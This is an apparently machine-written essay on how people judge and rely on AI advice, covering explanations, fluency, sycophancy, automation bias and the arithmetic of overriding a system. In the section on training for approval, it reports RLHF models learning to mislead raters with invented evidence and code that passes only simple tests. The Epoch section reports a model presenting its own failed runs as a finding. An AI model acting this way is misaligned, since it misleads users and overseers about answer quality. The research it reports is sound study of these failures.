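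People say they don't understand how medical algorithms reach decisions, and they prefer doctors partly for that reason. But few patients know how a dermatologist tells a harmless mole from a cancerous one. They may mistake familiarity with her white coat and magnifier for knowing how she decides. People tend to think they can explain something until they have to, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

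The first experiment tested for the illusion. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin. They rated how well they understood the process, explained it in writing, and then rated their understanding again. If writing the explanation lowered their rating, they had overestimated their understanding at first.

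Cadario (2020), a conference poster about an earlier version of the research, reports average ratings of understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. After people wrote an explanation, their ratings fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm, a drop that was not statistically significant. People had overestimated their understanding of doctors more than their understanding of algorithms. The exercise reduced the gap between the two by a little over a third, from 1.09 points to 0.69. The remaining gap exists either because people really do know more about how doctors work or because writing one explanation doesn't remove the whole illusion.

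In two more experiments, some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm makes a diagnosis, and others saw no diagram. One diagram showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless moles and a library of cancerous ones, then rating the risk as low or high. Participants rated their understanding and how likely they would be to use the service, again from 1 to 7.

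| Average rating | Doctor, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: understanding | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| One experiment: willingness to use | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| Other experiment: understanding | 5.20 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 5.92 |
| Other experiment: willingness to use | 5.73 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

The diagram raised willingness to use the algorithm by 0.70 points in one experiment and 0.83 in the other, without making people less willing to see a doctor. It closed the gap between doctor and algorithm in one experiment, but a gap of 0.58 points remained in the other among people who had seen it, so they had other reasons for preferring a doctor.

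The advertising study tested whether this carries over to behaviour. For five days the researchers ran two Google advertisements for SkinVision, an app that checks moles. One described the algorithm as checking whether moles are cancerous, and the other as checking how similar they are "in shape/size/color to cancerous moles". People clicked on the first 3.29% of the time and on the second 6.36% of the time, out of 14,013 appearances in total. The second advertisement was also more specific, and it contained words that a worried person might have typed into the search box. Clicking on an advertisement also doesn't commit anyone to installing the app or following its advice. Still, the advertisement that explained more about the algorithm had almost double the click rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hiding how a system works attracts customers.

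These experiments changed how well people *felt* they understood the algorithm, which is different from making it less opaque. A patient who has seen the diagram with the two libraries still doesn't know which properties of a photograph the algorithm responds to, or which cancers it tends to miss. Yet average felt understanding in one experiment rose from 4.20 to 5.71, higher than the 5.31 for a doctor without a diagram. Some participants had probably come to overestimate how well they understood the algorithm, as they already did with doctors.

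### Who knows which jokes a friend will like

In *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found a similar aversion where much less was at stake: predicting which jokes people would find funny. The task ought to favour humans, since humour is personal and friends know what makes each other laugh. According to *It's No Joke*, the researchers recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and used 33 jokes.

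Each participant rated jokes, then saw their partner's ratings of four jokes and predicted the partner's ratings of eight others. A recommender system did the same task. It had no access to the jokes' meaning and worked from the ratings of 454 people (Valley News, 2016). If people who liked the four sample jokes tended to like a fifth, the system predicted that this person would like it too. It was more accurate than the participants, and in further contests with thousands of people, it beat strangers, friends and family.

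People were nonetheless reluctant to rely on the recommender. Yeomans and colleagues attribute part of this to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. That belief is doubtful, as it is with dermatologists. The recommender's method can be explained in a sentence or two, while a wife who predicts that her husband will laugh at a joke probably couldn't say how she knows. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers couldn't say why they had picked a pair of stockings either. The recommender is less opaque than a human recommender in the sense used here, but it seems more opaque because people aren't used to it.

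### Preferring not to know

People may also avoid an explanation because they would rather not know what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had experimental participants act as lenders who used an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the system had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been most profitable.

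When participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. Apparently, people wanted to profit from the predictions without finding out that they were discriminating. In Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Chan says that people who use AI are not "perfectly rational Bayesian agents".

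Here people did choose opacity when they could have had an explanation, but mainly to protect their bonuses and perhaps their consciences, rather than out of awe. A hiring manager might have the same motive for not asking how software ranks applicants.

In another of Chan's experiments, people undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. Suppose a lender knows that an applicant has just started a good job, but the system predicts that the applicant will default. The lender should probably overrule the prediction if it is based on the applicant's old unemployment record, but take it seriously if it is based on a string of missed payments. With an explanation, she would know which case she is in, but to see its value in advance she has to imagine both cases and what she would do in each. Participants didn't reason this way. Some people who use a system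 without asking how it works may therefore not see how an explanation would help them, rather than being attracted or put off by the system's opacity.

A company can satisfy some customers who want an explanation without revealing how its system works. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology company and several online experiments that distinguished explanations of *how* an algorithm decides from explanations of *why* it exists. For example, a bank might tell a rejected customer that its algorithm weighs income against debt, or that it exists to stop people borrowing more than they can repay. Participants considered explanations of why the algorithm exists fair even when it pursued a fair goal by unfair means.

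### What might reconcile the results

The stakes alone don't explain the difference. People were wary of algorithms that check for cancer and ones that choose jokes, while the employees who accepted the opaque model were making moderately important decisions about stock. Higher stakes may strengthen the aversion, but showing that would require an experiment that varies the stakes and keeps the system the same.

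Having a human alternative matters more. A patient who compares an algorithm with a doctor notices that she doesn't understand the algorithm but overlooks that she doesn't understand the doctor either. At Tapestry, the allocator's alternative was her own judgement, and she could easily use it to overrule a formula but not a model she couldn't question. But the alternative can't be the whole explanation, because each participant in the skin cancer experiments rated only one provider, and the diagram made people more willing to use the algorithm even though nobody was offering them a doctor.

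Opacity can only put people off if they notice it. In the skin cancer experiments, the researchers asked participants how well they understood the algorithm just before asking whether they would use it, which may have made them notice how little they understood. Chatbot users have less reason to notice, since nearly half of them think the chatbot looks up its answers, according to the Searchlight survey. The fluent reasons a chatbot gives on request may also have the same effect as the diagram of the two libraries. Findings about skin scanners and recommenders may therefore overstate how much opacity deters people from using chatbots.

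The most promising explanation is that choosing a system differs from accepting one of its answers. Someone deciding whether to use a skin cancer app has no diagnosis to dispute yet, and a description of the method makes her more willing to use it by reassuring her that the method is sensible. An allocator who already has a system and disagrees with a number it produced can use the visible workings to object to that number. Explaining how a system works could therefore make people more likely to adopt it but less likely to follow it afterwards. Chan's lenders partly fit this pattern, since seeing a reason they objected to led them to override the recommendation.

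However, Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* describes an experiment in which how interpretable the AI was made no significant difference to how much people trusted its advice. Participants made a forecast, saw the AI's forecast and could then revise their own. The researchers measured trust by the "weight of advice", which is the change in a person's forecast divided by the distance between their first forecast and the AI's. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it exactly scores 1. Showing how an AI works may therefore reduce acceptance only when people feel able to argue with what they see.

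The allocators were in that position. They knew the shops and the products, and could think of reasons why last week's sales were unusual. They accepted the opaque model because they couldn't use what they knew to find fault with it, which is different from a layperson being dazzled by a machine. Someone who had never worked in retail would find less to object to in the simple formula, so hiding it might change her decisions very little.

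## How people judge answers they cannot check

An allocator who overrules a recommendation about how many handbags to send a shop can find out within weeks whether the shop ran out, but the woman with the sore back may never find out whether the chatbot advised her well. Her back might have improved without the paracetamol, and ibuprofen could have raised her blood pressure without her feeling it.

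### Credence goods

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. The idea comes from Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Shoppers can see a coat's colour before buying it and learn how tinned tuna tastes by eating it. But a patient whose surgeon removes her appendix feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Darby and Karni studied how this affects sellers' honesty. A mechanic who both diagnoses a fault and sells the repair can recommend work the car doesn't need, and an owner whose car runs well afterwards has no reason to suspect anything.

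The owner could pay a second mechanic to take a look, so whether something is a credence good depends on how hard it is for the buyer to check. The chatbot's advice about ibuprofen is a credence good for the woman but not for a pharmacist. Many other chatbot answers aren't credence goods for anyone. For example, a cook soon finds out whether a recipe works.

Heavy users of a chatbot don't necessarily get better at spotting its wrong answers. People who buy the same tuna every week learn whether they like it, but people who ask a chatbot medical questions every week don't similarly learn whether its answers are right. They have to judge an answer by how well it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds, and whether it fits what they already believed. As with Sperber's baffling paragraphs, each of these cues helps only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

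### Fluency

A person's clear writing about drug interactions is some evidence that she understands them, because people who don't know a subject tend to be vague or make revealing mistakes. A language model can write equally fluent paragraphs whether or not the content is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that users therefore mistake fluency for reliability. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), fluent answers also weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially in novices.

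In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how laypeople judge medical advice. They showed 300 participants answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and others by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they would be likely to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which could have harmed them.

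*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in three experiments on legal advice with 288 people. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. In the third experiment they had to guess the author, and they scored 0.59, where guessing at random would give 0.5. They could tell the two apart to some extent, so the preference can't rest entirely on mistaking the model for a lawyer. The participants weren't necessarily making a mistake, because the experiments measured willingness to act and not whether the advice was right. The model's advice was shorter than the lawyers' and used more complex language.

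### Length

People did not favor the lawyers' longer answers, but length does affect their judgments when the same model writes all the answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 answers, either to trivia questions or to multiple-choice questions that ranged from school to professional level. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the harder questions themselves.

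In one experiment, researchers had language models write explanations of different lengths for their answers. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase indicating the level of confidence.

The longer explanations didn't help participants detect errors. If we pick a right answer and a wrong one at random, a person who can detect errors should usually have given the right one a higher probability of being correct, while someone who is guessing would do so half the time. Participants did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

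People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60% on the same measure, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities were thus a fairly good guide to which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers couldn't get that information from the explanations.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review experiments in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

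### Expressed confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer. The instruction determined the phrase, regardless of how likely the model was to be right. People still judged answers that began with doubt much less likely to be correct. Their judgements improved when the phrase matched the model's internal probability, so people do understand such language. But a model's tone often has little to do with its accuracy.

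People can notice an overconfident tone when they have something to compare it with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants read pairs of responses, one neutral and one written to steer the user. They readily spotted overconfidence and unfounded agreement but often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, particularly when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Chatbot users rarely see a neutral version for comparison, so they probably notice less than the participants did.

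### Agreement with what the user already believes

It is reasonable to be reassured when an independent adviser agrees with you. If the woman answers 60% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, her adviser answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right 54% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. So when they agree, the chance that they are right is 54 out of 58, or 93%. But if the adviser repeats whatever she seems to believe, they will always agree, and the chance that she is right will still be 60%.

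Chatbots are somewhere between these two advisers because they tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that sycophancy reinforces users' existing beliefs and discourages them from evaluating the answer.

An experiment on fact-checking hints at how prior belief interferes with judging answers even without sycophancy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. People who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to choose the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

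This may be because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer from search results as the wrong answer. For a question about the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, they used elephants instead of the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins. Someone who half-remembers an article about elephants and mirrors would feel that the chatbot had confirmed what she thought she knew.

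### Who checks and who copies

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could look up anything they liked. A button beside each question opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 never opened one.

The researchers detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong chatbot answers elsewhere. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that judgement was a poor guide because it also led them to reject many right answers. Checking seems to have been mostly a personal habit. People who trusted chatbots less checked more, but trust was measured after the questions, so some participants may have lost trust because they had checked and found an error.

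Opening ordinary websites was not associated with better answers either, but consulting another AI tool was, mainly because it reassured people when the chatbot was right. These results may not hold for everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict. They had little choice, since current chatbots correctly answered most of the questions in an existing collection of chatbot failures.

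Half the participants saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!" and to include emojis and emotional language. These participants were more likely to agree with the wrong answers. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rewriting would raise a typical participant's chance of picking the chatbot's wrong answer from roughly 35% to 53%.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied how 77 participants, mostly students, used a chatbot's answers to rank items for a survival quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and logged every click, keystroke and paste. Participants whose final work contained few of the errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who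 let more errors through skipped the reading, copied whole passages and kept going back to the chatbot's text.

Some people in the second group doubted part of the answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question about it, but then accepted the error. Their behaviour shows why Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately. These people had doubts and made some attempt to check, but their only source was the chatbot they doubted. Copying was probably more common than it would be elsewhere, because the time limits made the chatbot necessary and the instructions warned that people who didn't use it might be paid less.

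### Training a model to win approval

If people respond to fluency, length and confidence, training a model on which of two answers they prefer can increase all three in its answers. This training improves accuracy when the raters can recognise the better answer, but raters who, like users, cannot check the answers will reward whichever one convinces them.

Here is an invented case with round numbers. A model gets 60% of questions right. Raters approve of right and wrong answers at these rates, depending on whether the writing is plain or polished:

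| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 80% |

Raters approve 58% of answers when the model writes plainly. Approval would rise to 86% if the model learned only to polish its writing, but to just 70% if it learned to get every question right and still wrote plainly. Training for approval would therefore favour polish over perfect accuracy. Polishing alone would also reduce the share of approved answers that are right from 72% to 63%, making approval a worse guide to whether an answer is correct.

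In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a small model's answers convinced people more often but weren't correct more often. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage or to programming problems. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. After the training, some wrong answers about the passages came with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests that people were likely to try.

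Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. But the evaluators were short of time, and the models were far weaker than current ones, so the figures don't measure how often today's chatbots mislead people. Developers can avoid the problem where a program can check the answer, as in formal mathematics. It is harder to avoid in medical or legal advice, where a person has to judge the answer.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed a large set of human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. In more recent experiments cited by Shi and colleagues, training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users said they were feeling vulnerable. Yazan and colleagues found in an experiment that warmth also made people more likely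 to accept errors, even though the answers contained the same facts. Training a chatbot to be friendlier could therefore lead it to make more errors and its users to catch fewer of them.

### What experts catch

In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, non-experts tended to overrule the model on questions where it was less accurate, but their own answers were even less accurate. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. The model was right on about half of all the questions, but on only 39% of those where they overruled it. Their own answers to those questions were right 33% of the time.

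*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares how 27 radiologists with different levels of experience responded to the same ratings, which they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists saw the rating for each mammogram before giving their own rating of how suspicious it looked. The researchers had deliberately made the supposed AI rating wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test.

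| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI rating was right, so a hospital with an accurate system might see little difference between its novices and its experts. The difference appeared only when the rating was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. They would surely have done better on those mammograms with no AI suggestion.

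People using AI can also fail at tasks they are able to do unaided. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

Some errors are hard to spot by reading, even for an expert. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a chatbot had made up. A made-up case can have a believable name, court and date, so a lawyer who reads it is little more likely than anyone else to notice that it is fake. She knows where to look it up and can do so in minutes, but only if she thinks to check.

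Laypeople may also not know what to tell the chatbot or which part of its reply matters. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues review, members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual sources.

### Epoch AI's graders

A buyer who can't grade a model's work may go by its benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on an index that combines many benchmarks, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and has people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)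 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

Each percentage is the share of checklist items met, so 65% doesn't mean that about two-thirds of the work was usable. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of tasks in October's round at 11. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also averaged 65% in that round, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. Hong, Burnham and Bye had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

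One of the October errors would have been very hard for an outsider to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set too low a cap on how much text they could write, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. "The models failed to answer in 22% of runs" sounds like an ordinary result to a reader who has never run such an experiment, but someone who has would probably ask about the cap.

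Epoch's graders had advantages that most experts at work don't. They were judging tasks that their colleagues do regularly, they had a checklist, and their only job was to find faults. But 11 tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and some of the grading reflects Epoch's taste, such as how a chart should look. The 17-point gap might be smaller or even reversed at a law firm. Still, the gap is evidence that people who would have to use two models' work can rate them quite differently even when the models look equal on a public index.

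The models judged this poorly too. In the November round, they preferred their own output to better human work. This also matters for training, because developers increasingly use models as graders.

### Judging one's own work with AI

When people use AI to produce something, judging their own performance includes judging the AI's answer. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test using AI, then estimate how many they had got right. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

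Without AI, the people who do worst on such tests usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) recounts that in the original 1999 experiments, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI. With the AI doing much of the reasoning, strong and weak participants overestimated themselves to a similar degree.

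People who rated their own AI literacy higher judged their logic scores less accurately. The researchers suggest that technical knowledge made them more confident without making them more precise. However, people who overrate their AI skills may well overrate their logic scores too. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about people who feel comfortable with AI, but it doesn't show whether people who actually know more about AI misjudge themselves.

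It also differs from a result in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing that chatbots make things up may help someone doubt a particular fact, but it's less obvious how it would help her see a flaw in a logical argument she has just found convincing. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than people realise. A user who never questions the first answer has few chances to discover that it was wrong.

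People who have used AI don't always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test and on average underestimated them, by 0.53 points in the group that had used AI without any further help and by 0.93 in the group without AI. The groups didn't differ reliably in how much they underestimated their scores or in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. If the final test measured what people could do unaided, as the paper's subject suggests, they were judging their own reasoning, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' participants were judging answers that AI had helped to write.

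## How far to rely on a system, given its accuracy and your own

A user who can't tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones may still do better by accepting them all than by answering alone. Another user may catch most of the chatbot's mistakes and still do worse than if she had accepted every answer, because she also replaces some right answers with wrong ones of her own. Simple algebra shows when each of these happens.

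### When overriding helps

Suppose a system answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and a user working alone would answer a share *u* correctly. She reads the system's answers, flags the ones she doubts, and replaces them with her own. She flags a share *h* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones.

She loses a right answer only if she flags it and her own answer is wrong, which happens to a share f(1 − u) of the right answers. She corrects a wrong answer only if she flags it and gets the question right herself, which happens to a share hu of the wrong ones. Her final accuracy is therefore

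a[1 − f(1 − u)] + (1 − a)hu

If she flags nothing, this comes to a, and if she flags everything, it comes to u. Overriding beats accepting everything when the gain, (1 − a)hu, is larger than the loss, af(1 − u). Rearranging gives

h/f > [a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − u)/u]

The right-hand side is the system's odds of being right divided by the user's odds. A system that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. A novice who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, so she must be more than six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. An expert who is right 90% of the time has the same odds as the system, so she only needs to be more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one.

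In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. Both users flag 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, a ratio of 3.

| | Novice (60% right alone) | Expert (90% right alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Right answers lost | 72 | 18 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 36 | 54 |
| Final number right | 864 | 936 |

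The two would score the same on a test of error detection, but the novice too often has no better answer to replace the one she rejects. She would have had 900 right answers if she had accepted everything. If she also overestimates her own accuracy at 90%, she will expect her corrections to add 36 right answers, but they will leave her with 36 fewer.

The required ratio rises quickly as systems improve:

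| User's accuracy alone | System 80% right | System 90% right | System 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.7 | 6 | 66 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 3 | 33 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1 | 11 |

The 0.4 means that the user is better than the system, so even overriding at random would help her.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice given without explanations and 37.7% given with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A novice who caught errors at a similar rate with a 90% accurate system would have to flag fewer than 7% of its right answers for flagging to improve overall accuracy.

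Put more simply, overriding the system helps when the novice's own answers to the questions she flags are more accurate than the system's. At a ratio of exactly 6, the system's answers to those questions are 60% right, which is no worse than her own.

### Questions that are hard for both

The formula makes two independence assumptions. One is that the user is equally likely to be right whether the system is right or wrong. The other is that she is as accurate on the questions she flags as on the rest.

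The first often fails because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose the novice is right 62% of the time when the system is right, but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy is still 60%, but the ratio she needs rises from 6 to 8.5 because she is less accurate on the questions where the system needs correcting.

The second can fail in her favour. A man who knows little about medicine may know a good deal about gout drugs because his brother takes them. If he objects only when a chatbot gets gout wrong, he might be right 90% of the time when he objects, and would then need a ratio of only 1, like the expert. His general medical knowledge hardly matters. But familiarity can mislead, as it did for the people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who were more likely to accept a wrong answer on a topic they said they knew.

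### Where opacity comes in

So far the user has had to judge each answer on its merits. She could also decide well when to rely on the system if she knew which kinds of question it gets wrong, but this is harder to learn when the system is opaque.

Suppose 80% of questions are usual and 20% are unusual. The system is right on 95% of the usual ones but only 50% of the unusual ones, so it is right 86% of the time overall. The user is equally accurate on both kinds. These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.

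| | Accepts everything | Answers everything herself | Accepts usual, answers unusual herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 70% right alone | 86% | 70% | 90% |
| Expert 90% right alone | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Only someone who can tell the two kinds apart has the choice in the last column. Without it, the first user should accept everything. Opacity lowers her accuracy by four percentage points, but the system is still well worth using. The expert also loses four points, and her best remaining choice is to ignore the system, even though it is more accurate than she is on four questions out of five.

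A user who sorts the questions this way never has to find a flaw in an answer. By rejecting every answer to an unusual question, she rejects 71% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones, a ratio of about 6, well above the 2.6 that the first user needs. She also doesn't have to understand the mechanism if she has a reliable list of the cases in which the system fails, though understanding the mechanism may be the only way to predict failures that nobody has seen yet.

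Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose instead that an error costs 1 on a usual question and 10 on an unusual one. If the 70% user accepts everything, her expected loss per question is

0.8 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.50 × 10 = 1.04

and if she answers everything herself, it is

0.8 × 0.30 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.84

She should now ignore the system, even though it is right 86% of the time and she is right only 70% of the time. Ignoring it becomes the better choice once errors on unusual questions are more than five times as harmful as other errors. If she could tell which questions were unusual, her expected loss would be 0.64.

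The woman with the sore back might be a healthy adult asking a usual question, or she might have kidney disease and take several drugs, which would make her question unusual. A wrong answer could do much more harm in the second case. She couldn't decide whether to rely on the chatbot from a single accuracy figure for health questions unless she also knew how its errors were spread across these groups and which group she belonged to.

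### How researchers score reliance

Experiments usually score appropriate reliance as the share of advice that people rightly accept or reject, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that researchers have not defined the term well. People can raise this score simply by accepting more advice. If a system is 90% accurate, someone who accepts all its advice without reading it scores 90%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people accepted advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

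Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer first and then see the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

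Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately makes trade-offs between them visible. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show similar examples with other kinds. People who saw examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features of the case mattered, but their relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The examples appear to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general.

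Whether that is a good trade depends on how common each kind of case is. If a system is 90% accurate and a novice is right 60% of the time, the system is right and the novice wrong on 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, of questions, and the reverse is true on 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. One more point of relative AI reliance therefore raises her accuracy six times as much as one more point of relative self-reliance, the same ratio as before. For the expert who is right 90% of the time, the two gains are equal. An explanation that makes people more compliant could therefore help novices but have no effect on experts, or harm them.

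Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the common definition leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several such studies, most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which is relying on it too much under the definition. The definition also depends on hindsight. Accepting an answer with a 90% chance of being right is sensible if the user has nothing better, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

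Their alternative uses only the questions on which the person and the system disagree, and compares what the person did with what an ideal decision-maker would have done with the same information. Suppose they disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right each time. The system is right on 54 of 60 familiar questions but only 10 of 40 unfamiliar ones. The person takes its answer on 50 of the familiar questions and 20 of the unfamiliar ones, choosing at random within each kind.

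| How she settles the 100 disagreements | Expected number right |
|---|---|
| Always her own answer | 36 |
| Always the system's answer | 64 |
| As she actually does | 66 |
| Best possible if she takes the system's answer 70 times | 79 |
| Best possible | 84 |

She could gain at most 20 right answers by combining the two sources, the difference between 84 and 64, but she gains 2. The ideal decision-maker would take the system's answer on the 60 familiar questions and no others. She takes it 70 times, which loses her 5 right answers even if she chooses the questions well. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 13 lost answers are discrimination loss, because she takes the system's answer on the wrong questions.

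The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did somewhat better than either people or the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't improved the results further because they led to overreliance. In the reanalysis, people accepted the AI's answers too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so a warning to trust the AI less would probably have helped little.

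The reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews gave a different result. The AI was so much better than the participants that accepting all its answers would have beaten nearly everything they did. Even an ideal combination of the two would have been only slightly better than the AI alone. The framework is therefore also useful for finding tasks where there is little point in asking people to use their own judgement.

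It does require knowing what the person answered before she saw the advice. People often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and once they have read its reply, nobody can find out what they would have thought without it.

### When the system beats the doctors

In these examples, the expert has been at least as good as the system. But in a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system called MAI-DxO did far better than doctors at diagnosis. MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors with different roles. Microsoft announced its results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

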